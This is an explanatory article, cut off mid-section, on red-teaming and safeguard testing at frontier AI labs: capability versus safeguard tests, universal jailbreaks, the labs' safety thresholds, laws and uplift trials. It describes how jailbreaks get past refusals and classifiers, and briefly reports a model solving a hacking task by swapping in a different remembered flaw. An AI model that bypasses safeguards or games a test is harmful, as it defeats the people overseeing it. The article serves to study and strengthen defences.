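# Red-teaming and safeguard testing at frontier AI labs, and whether they can stop determined misuse

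## What is tested before a model is released

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its failures before an enemy does. During the Cold War, the US military used designated "enemy" teams to challenge its own strategies, and companies later authorised hackers to break into their networks (WTOP, 2026). Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now red-team their models, the large systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

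AI developers worry about misuse because a model that can help a chemist plan an experiment, or a network engineer find a weak point, may also help someone make a poison or break into a hospital's computers. They therefore use safeguards meant to keep a model from giving harmful help, including training it to refuse, filters, account checks and monitoring. Before releasing a powerful model, developers try to find out how much harm it could help someone do, then attack the safeguards to see whether they work.

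People use "red-teaming" loosely for all of this. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the term's usual meaning in AI for drifting from its roots in computer security, where the aim is to defend a system against malicious opponents. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that an exercise in critical thinking has narrowed into a search for flaws in individual models. The drift matters for misuse because a real attacker faces a whole product rather than a model alone, and the developer can close accounts and may have staff watching.

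### Two questions that need separate tests

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard test checks whether an attacker can get at those abilities in the released product. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), capability tests show whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming shows whether they are sufficient.

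The result of a capability test misleads without that of a safeguard test, and vice versa. In an invented example, a school wants a homework assistant that explains a subject but never writes a pupil's essay. To test capability, the teachers have a version without that restriction write twenty essays, which they mark blind. To test the safeguard, they give some older pupils the restricted version for an afternoon and offer a prize to anyone who gets an essay out of it.

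Labs need to test what a model can do separately from whether its safeguards hold. Suppose a school is considering an AI product that is restricted from writing pupils' essays. Teachers mark twenty essays from an unrestricted version, and pupils try to get essays from the restricted one. If the school knew only that the twenty essays earned top marks, it would turn the product down, though perhaps no pupil could get an essay from it. If it knew only that a pupil got an essay within ten minutes, it would be alarmed, even if the essays were too poor for any teacher to accept and the restriction made no difference. Mixing the tests is worse. If the teachers request their twenty essays from the restricted version, it refuses every time and looks incapable, even though a pupil who gets round the restriction could get top-grade essays.

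AI testers avoid that last mistake by running capability tests on a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse requests. Government testers need the same access. NIST, the US standards agency, said in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give the government models with reduced or removed safeguards.

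The unrestricted model is also the baseline for the safeguard test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that grades each answer an attacker extracts on a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model would have given. Without that comparison, a tester may count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is wrong or no novice could follow it.

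When a capability test shows that a model cannot help with a particular harm, the developer can argue on that basis alone that misuse is implausible. That argument is becoming harder to make. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that every leading model the Institute was then testing beat human experts at diagnosing what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Once a model can help with a harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse.

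### One bad answer and a whole project

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Most of the examples that constantly circulate on social media show a model producing one offensive or forbidden reply. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) distinguishes these one-offs from universal jailbreaks, which he compares to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model.

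An attacker with a large project needs one trick that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question. Building a weapon, for example, involves many stages, each with its own questions, and things go wrong that raise more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs a hundred answers. An attacker who has to devise a new trick for each one, at three hours per trick, needs 300 hours, and every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. An attacker who spends thirty hours finding one trick that works on nearly everything needs about a tenth of the time and can share the trick with others.

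Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary in strictness. Clymer and colleagues define it as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input to which the model responds as it would with no restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute uses "universal" for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. An attack that succeeds on seven requests in ten would meet only the looser definition, yet it could still help with most of a project. The looser definition is more useful for judging danger, provided that testers also publish the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or of attempts on which the attack gets real help.

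### The order of the work

Developers differ in the details, but the work before and after a release follows roughly this sequence:

1. The developer chooses which harms to prevent and which attackers to stop. It usually starts from a safety framework, its own published rules on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises turning each rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model", and the developer writes down beside it which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
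2. Testers measure the model's ability, with the safeguards off.
3. The developer builds safeguards in several layers and sets out what each layer should do.
4. Red teams attack the safeguards. In the procedure of Clymer and colleagues, specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the realistic paths to a harm. Each red-team member then tries to get those requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent.
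5. The developer decides on release. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.
6. After release the developer watches for misuse and goes on attacking its own safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would have it repair them, or in an extreme case restrict access to the model, before the estimated risk passes a limit fixed in advance.

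In practice, the steps don't always run in order. A successful attack in step 4 sends the developer back to step 3. The UK AI Security Institute wants developers to consider their plan for later checks when they decide on release, since safeguards that work at release may fail against a later jailbreak. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that reach "Critical", the upper capability threshold in its framework, whether or not it plans to release them.

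If the developer leaves a kind of attacker out in step 1, no one imitates that attacker in step 4, and the evidence for the decision in step 5 doesn't cover that kind of attack. More testing of the same sort won't provide the missing evidence.

### Who does the testing

The developer runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. Its red team may consist of employees, contractors or outside users. Many developers also pay independent bug hunters a bounty for each jailbreak they report. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer also buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Because the developer has an interest in the result, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

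The UK AI Security Institute is the most prominent of those third parties. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its trends report. It tests capability with question sets, long written tasks, simulated networks and studies of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools they have. It tests safeguards by having staff pose as attackers. Davies describes his team's work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on its classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that read requests and answers and block what looks harmful. In both cases the team found attacks, reported them and helped fix the weaknesses.

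Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

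The centre is small for that task. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It also had no permanent head then and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer see its test results.

The centre gets some help from companies. The data firm Scale AI worked with it to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. In most cases where they recognised that a question might be dangerous, they answered it anyway. DualChem is therefore a rare test of both ability and safeguards, but its questions are worded plainly and do not imitate a person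 trying to get round a refusal.

A separate American programme deals with hacking. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, shares responsibility for a classified test of the models' hacking ability. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps: a major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

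The White House settled the details of the hacking tests in August but did not immediately disclose what they measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). It later refused to give key documents on the programme to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Based on what is public, the programme tests a model's capability, and the score would not indicate whether someone with an ordinary account could use it.

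### The attacker with money and time

Clymer and colleagues' argument covers novice attackers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team's members must be more competent on average than these novices, have comparable resources and have good reason to try hard. If they need many hours to get harmful requests answered, novices should need at least as many.

This reasoning doesn't hold for a well-resourced attacker, meaning a group or state with money, skilled staff, time, and many accounts or computers of its own. The red team is probably weaker than such an attacker. If the red team gives up after two weeks, the developer has learned what those people can do in two weeks, but much less about what a larger team could do in a year if it can lose a hundred accounts and carry on. The school in the example would have the same problem if its pupils had one afternoon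 to win the prize and a determined cheat had all term.

Published standards do not always distinguish between casual and determined attackers. For example, OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to claim that malicious users "cannot elicit the necessary capability" because the model refuses harmful tasks and resists jailbreaks. That wording covers both a bored teenager and a state laboratory, but ample evidence that safeguards would stop the teenager may be nearly worthless for judging whether they would stop the laboratory. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work, and outlines one that would rate them separately against different kinds of attacker. Davies, whose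 team has broken every system it has tested, thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

If testers matched a funded, patient group in skill, money and time, attacked the whole product, and kept trying as their methods improved, their failure would be strong evidence that such a group would also fail. Otherwise, anyone making that claim would have to explain why the testers' failure predicts the group's.

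## Deciding which harms and which attackers the safeguards must stop

A developer decides most of what its later tests must show when it writes its safety framework. The framework requires safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, which developers call a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one that September.

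A threshold determines only when safeguards become necessary. Judging a red team's results also requires knowing how good the safeguards must be and against which attackers, and the frameworks are much vaguer about both.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has two weapons thresholds, both for chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of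 dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-1, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that neither using the product nor stealing the model's weights (the files that make up the model) will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That probably requires a strong case that jailbreaks cannot get around the safeguards reliably and for long.

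Anthropic plans to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for CB-1. These include red-teaming, bounties for jailbreaks, checks on trusted users who get exemptions, and classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. A tester could check the classifier promise by running the same attacks on the old and new versions. But a pass would only show that the new ones are no worse, and attackers may have improved in the meantime. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation it makes to the industry for CB-1 but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

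The recommendation is much more demanding at CB-2, where even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most likely threats early. The company could therefore carry out its whole plan without showing that a well-resourced group would fail. ASL-3 was not designed for such a group either. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it described the ASL-3 standard for deployed models as aimed mainly at actors of "relatively modest resources and expertise".

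Anthropic mentions states directly at a different threshold, for models that could automate the work of top research teams. There it recommends that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), a March 2025 update added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Two months later, the company stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this.

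The policy has also become less binding. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had the required safeguards. If it couldn't add them immediately, it had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its promise to meet such a standard whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may well be right, but outsiders can no longer infer from a release that the safeguards met the standard Anthropic recommends.

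### Mythos 5 and the well-resourced attacker

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, had extra safeguards on biology and hacking. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. In the system card, the document that reports a model's tests, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. But Anthropic thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that it could probably speed up expert teams' work on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

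Anthropic had reworded the threshold shortly before, on 26 May. Under the older wording, which *CB Threat Models* summarises, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, harm comparable with COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace the experts, which is a stricter test than significant help. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 sounds much like the "significant help" of the old wording. Whether the model would have crossed the old threshold also depends on how damaging the resulting weapons could be, and the summary judgment does not settle that.

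Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new threshold covers only one route to a new weapon, replacing scarce experts. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the developer to act as if a plainly dangerous model had crossed the threshold when it falls short on a technicality. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 fits the, second case. The company put new classifiers on Fable 5 to restrict advanced biological research and began a scheme to give vetted users access to the model's full abilities in biology. Good judgment of this kind protects people, but outsiders can't check it against a rule.

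Anthropic wrote in the system card that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so even a perfect record against jailbreaks would not measure the risk from theft.

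An attacker need not be a state to find a route that no one tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its platforms for contractors who rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the CB-1 attacker. A red team that attacked only the public product would have missed this, which is a good reason for a standard to list the routes to the model as well as the people who might use them.

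### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's framework, released in April 2025, has two thresholds in each area. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model as one that could open unprecedented routes. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices with basic relevant training enough help to create a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological threat without human help.

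In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity, unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

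Before OpenAI deploys a High model, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that OpenAI commits itself to little because it sets no level of assurance, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

OpenAI had to improvise some of that response in August 2026. After several days of tests on Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, had automated monitors watch the model wherever it acted as an agent, and expanded its tests of the safeguards. These steps are substantial, but OpenAI did not name an attacker whom the strengthened safeguards should stop, so outsiders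 cannot tell from the announcement when it would have tested enough.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to moderate resources enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. A cyber level covers comparable help with high-impact attacks. When a model reaches a level, the company builds and tests safeguards and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. It makes the model generally available only after an internal body finds the safety case adequate.

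| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Recommended: such teams are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Planned: protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
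| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Novices with basic relevant training | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or anyone if the model works alone | The same, during development as well |
| OpenAI: High and Critical, cyber | No one in particular | As for biology and chemistry |
| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to moderate resources | A safety case that the company's reviewers find adequate |
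| Google DeepMind: cyber | No one in particular | The same |

All three companies plainly intend to stop a lone novice seeking a biological weapon. It is less clear whether they also intend to stop skilled individuals. A threshold describes the person whom the model would make dangerous, but the safeguards may need to stop other people too. A trained virologist might get plenty of use out of a model that has just become good enough to help a novice. OpenAI's framework could be read as covering "severe harm" by the virologist or as requiring only that novices fail, and these readings call for very different red teams.

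Anthropic's recommendation includes funded groups, but it makes no firm promise about them, and Google DeepMind's weapons level covers only attackers with up to moderate resources. None of the three companies commits to stopping a state from misusing a released model to make a biological weapon.

For hacking, the companies describe the model and its targets but not the attacker. One reason is that developers find it hard to set cyber thresholds and to tell when a model has reached them, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which Mowshowitz finds odd. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to comply with the law.

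Types of attacker are also becoming harder to tell apart in this field. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases up to August, finds that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A developer that classifies hackers by team size may therefore underestimate one person with several good models. It would do better to write down which AI tools it assumes the attacker already has.

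### What an outside assessment found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure only what companies promised in writing, and companies may have done more or less than that.

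The most important part for safeguard testing is risk tolerance, the greatest risk a developer will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining one. The researchers want each developer to pair a measure of danger with a measure of control. For example, if a model reached a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards would also have to reach a certain score, and the developer would explain why that keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. They faulted one developer for having no quantitative threshold for its deployment safeguards. Without such a threshold, a developer can report a worrying capability result and a mixed red-teaming result and still declare the safeguards sufficient.

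Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its policy. It now publishes reports every three to six months that set out its view of the remaining risk, and testers can use its definition of a well-resourced team. But it has dropped detailed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid", and instead states what argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers the argument should address. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

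There is a case for Anthropic's flexibility, since a fixed number can go out of date within months and a developer under pressure may train its safeguards to pass one particular test. But METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that a framework can be specific without being rigid, at least about capability. In it, a model enters a cyber risk tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced abilities. METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient, but a reader can see what would trigger them.

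### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require safety frameworks without saying how well safeguards must perform. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law gives developers a reason to be vague, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to withstand a specified type of attacker for a specified time than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

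It also matters which document a promise appears in, because SB 53's fines probably don't cover promises made only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic, the first major developer to detail its plans for the law according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), complies through its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy.

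New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but if those tests were weak, a clean audit may be little evidence that the safeguards work.

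In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework covering four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They define tiers of risk and the safeguards for each. METR, which based its example framework mainly on the code, notes that the code lets developers choose tiers and safeguards other than METR's. Signatories therefore have to set their own standard, and the code does not set a maximum attack success rate for their safeguards.

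### Describing the attacker

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should describe the attacker before they design a test. Medical researchers register the analysis they plan before a trial, so that they can't choose a flattering one once the data are in. Zhang wants red teams to do the same with their assumptions about the attacker. His description has six attributes, each with several tiers:

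- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as microbiology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

Zhang separates these attributes because an attacker may have one without another. For example, a rich group may know no biology, or a brilliant student may have no laboratory. The term "well-resourced" doesn't distinguish between such cases, so two red teams that both claim to imitate a well-resourced attacker may imitate quite different people. Zhang wrote mainly about open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one after release, but thinks every developer should use such profiles. Even with a profile, a failed attack doesn't prove that a system is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but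 "cannot show that it is safe".

Under the UK AI Security Institute's principles, the developer should also describe in advance the attackers it is defending against, then justify its conclusion using both its evidence and its plan for later checks. The Institute lets the developer choose how strong the safeguards must be. Its procedure is most useful for exposing a weak choice, because a reader can compare the stated requirement with the test the developer ran.

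### Turning a slogan into a claim

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard originally required safeguards to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. No experiment could refute a developer's claim to meet this requirement, because "persistent" is undefined. If a red team breaks the safeguards after a month, the developer can reply that few real attackers would persist that long. If the team gives up after a day, the developer can say that a day of attempts counts as persistent.

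Suppose a developer wrote this instead, with invented numbers:

> Four people with biology degrees, one of them an experienced jailbreaker, have $100,000, fifty accounts and twelve weeks of full-time work. They will not get accurate and complete answers to more than 20 of 100 questions about making and spreading a known pathogen.

The claim specifies a harm, an attacker, a budget and a time. At forty hours a week, the four people have 1,920 hours between them. The developer can test the claim by hiring a team that fits the description. If the team gets 21 answers, the claim is false. Including the fifty accounts extends the test to the rest of the product. If staff notice the attack and close every account before the twenty-first answer, the safeguards have held, even if the team found a working jailbreak.

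Several details would still need to be decided in advance. The specialists who write the questions should not show them to the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise block those hundred questions and little else. The graders can again use the helpful-only model's answers as the baseline for "accurate and complete". The developer also has to say how many teams will try, since a single team may perform unusually poorly over the twelve weeks.

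The limit of 20 also needs to be justified. Anthropic has described the most worrying jailbreaks as those that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a field. That definition would put the limit at 50 and allow an attack that got 40 answers, which could help a project substantially. A simple count also treats every question alike. If fifteen of the hundred questions concern the stage at which most groups fail, an attack that gets answers to only those fifteen stays under the limit of 20 but may be more dangerous than one that gets answers to forty easy questions. The developer could set a separate limit of, say, two for that stage. Other developers might still choose different limits, because the field has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic noted when it proposed a scale for jailbreaks.

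The developer would need a second claim and a much more expensive test to cover a group with $5 million, a dozen specialists and two years. It would also need to test its computer security to cover a state that might steal the weights, because the number of questions the model leaves unanswered doesn't show whether the weights are secure.

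## Measuring what the model could do without safeguards

Safeguards that keep four people with $100,000 from getting answers matter only if the answers would help them. To measure that help, developers give the model questions and tasks that a computer can grade, ask experts to probe it, and run trials in which some people work with the model and others work without it. Trials can take months, so developers rely heavily on the other two methods.

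### Questions and tasks that a computer can mark

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested, before releasing Astra in September, whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work, mostly about experiments that had gone wrong, because it thinks hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting are among a novice's main obstacles. Experts also answered the questions, and OpenAI used a strong expert score as the threshold for concern.

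| Question set | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because Astra refused some of the questions. On the hands-on set, its score of 63.3% is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, well below the threshold. OpenAI counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct to get an upper bound, which raises the total to 54. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions. By that method, Astra would have about 38 out of 44, or 86%. Whether Astra passes the threshold therefore depends on how the tester scores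 the 16 questions that Astra refused or deliberately answered incompletely.

A helpful-only model removes most of this guesswork, and OpenAI used one when it tested for the higher, Critical threshold in biology. But such a model isn't always the strongest version. When OpenAI asked the models to predict how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher score, which is right for a test meant to find the most a model can do.

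Astra passed the threshold on three of the four sets, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. Astra passed none of the four thresholds for Critical. OpenAI admits those thresholds were hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Scores can also be too high. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, remembered a different published flaw and used that one instead. OpenAI then built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

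Even a perfect question set measures only what the model knows or can do on a computer, not whether a person using the model could do the work in a laboratory.

### What experts add

Expert review can make a high score less alarming by raising doubts about whether the answer would work in practice. On a test of getting past biosecurity screening, SecureBio gave one of the helpful-only model's answers full marks on both criteria. But when its experts reviewed the answer, they found possible problems with efficiency and reliability and were unsure whether it was feasible.

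Experts can also set problems that no one has solved, which is how OpenAI reached its most serious finding about Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the first OpenAI had put at that level. OpenAI's experts had asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong defences. They supervised the work but could not suggest ideas, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human help. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

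Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and its detailed public account covers one browser and one operating system, which is arguably not many. OpenAI was still right to use the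 higher rating, because those two successes prove that Astra can do such work, while its failures in Irregular's tests may only mean that it needed more time or a different set-up.

Expert probing has a different weakness in biology, where testers can't safely carry the attack through to the end. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, so nobody finds out whether a person could have used it. Red teams also rarely check what a motivated person could have achieved with a search engine. If a model explains a step found in textbooks, the red team may record a success even though the attacker has gained almost nothing.

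This is a strong objection to using red-teaming to measure uplift, though it matters less for safeguard tests, which a developer can pair with a capability test.

### Trials with and without the model

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. They measure uplift by dividing the score of people with the model by the score of people without it. If 10% of people complete a task without the model and 25% with it, the uplift is 2.5.

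The ratio is easy to understand but doesn't show the absolute numbers. An increase in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives the same uplift as an increase from 20% to 100%, though the second would produce many more successful attackers. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

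The nine earlier evaluations in their review are hard to compare. Four have no reported sample size. The uplifts that could be calculated ranged from 0.94, meaning people did slightly worse with the model, to 2.5 in an Anthropic trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. Most of these trials tested writing or planning, so they couldn't show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

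*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

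The participants attempted five tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

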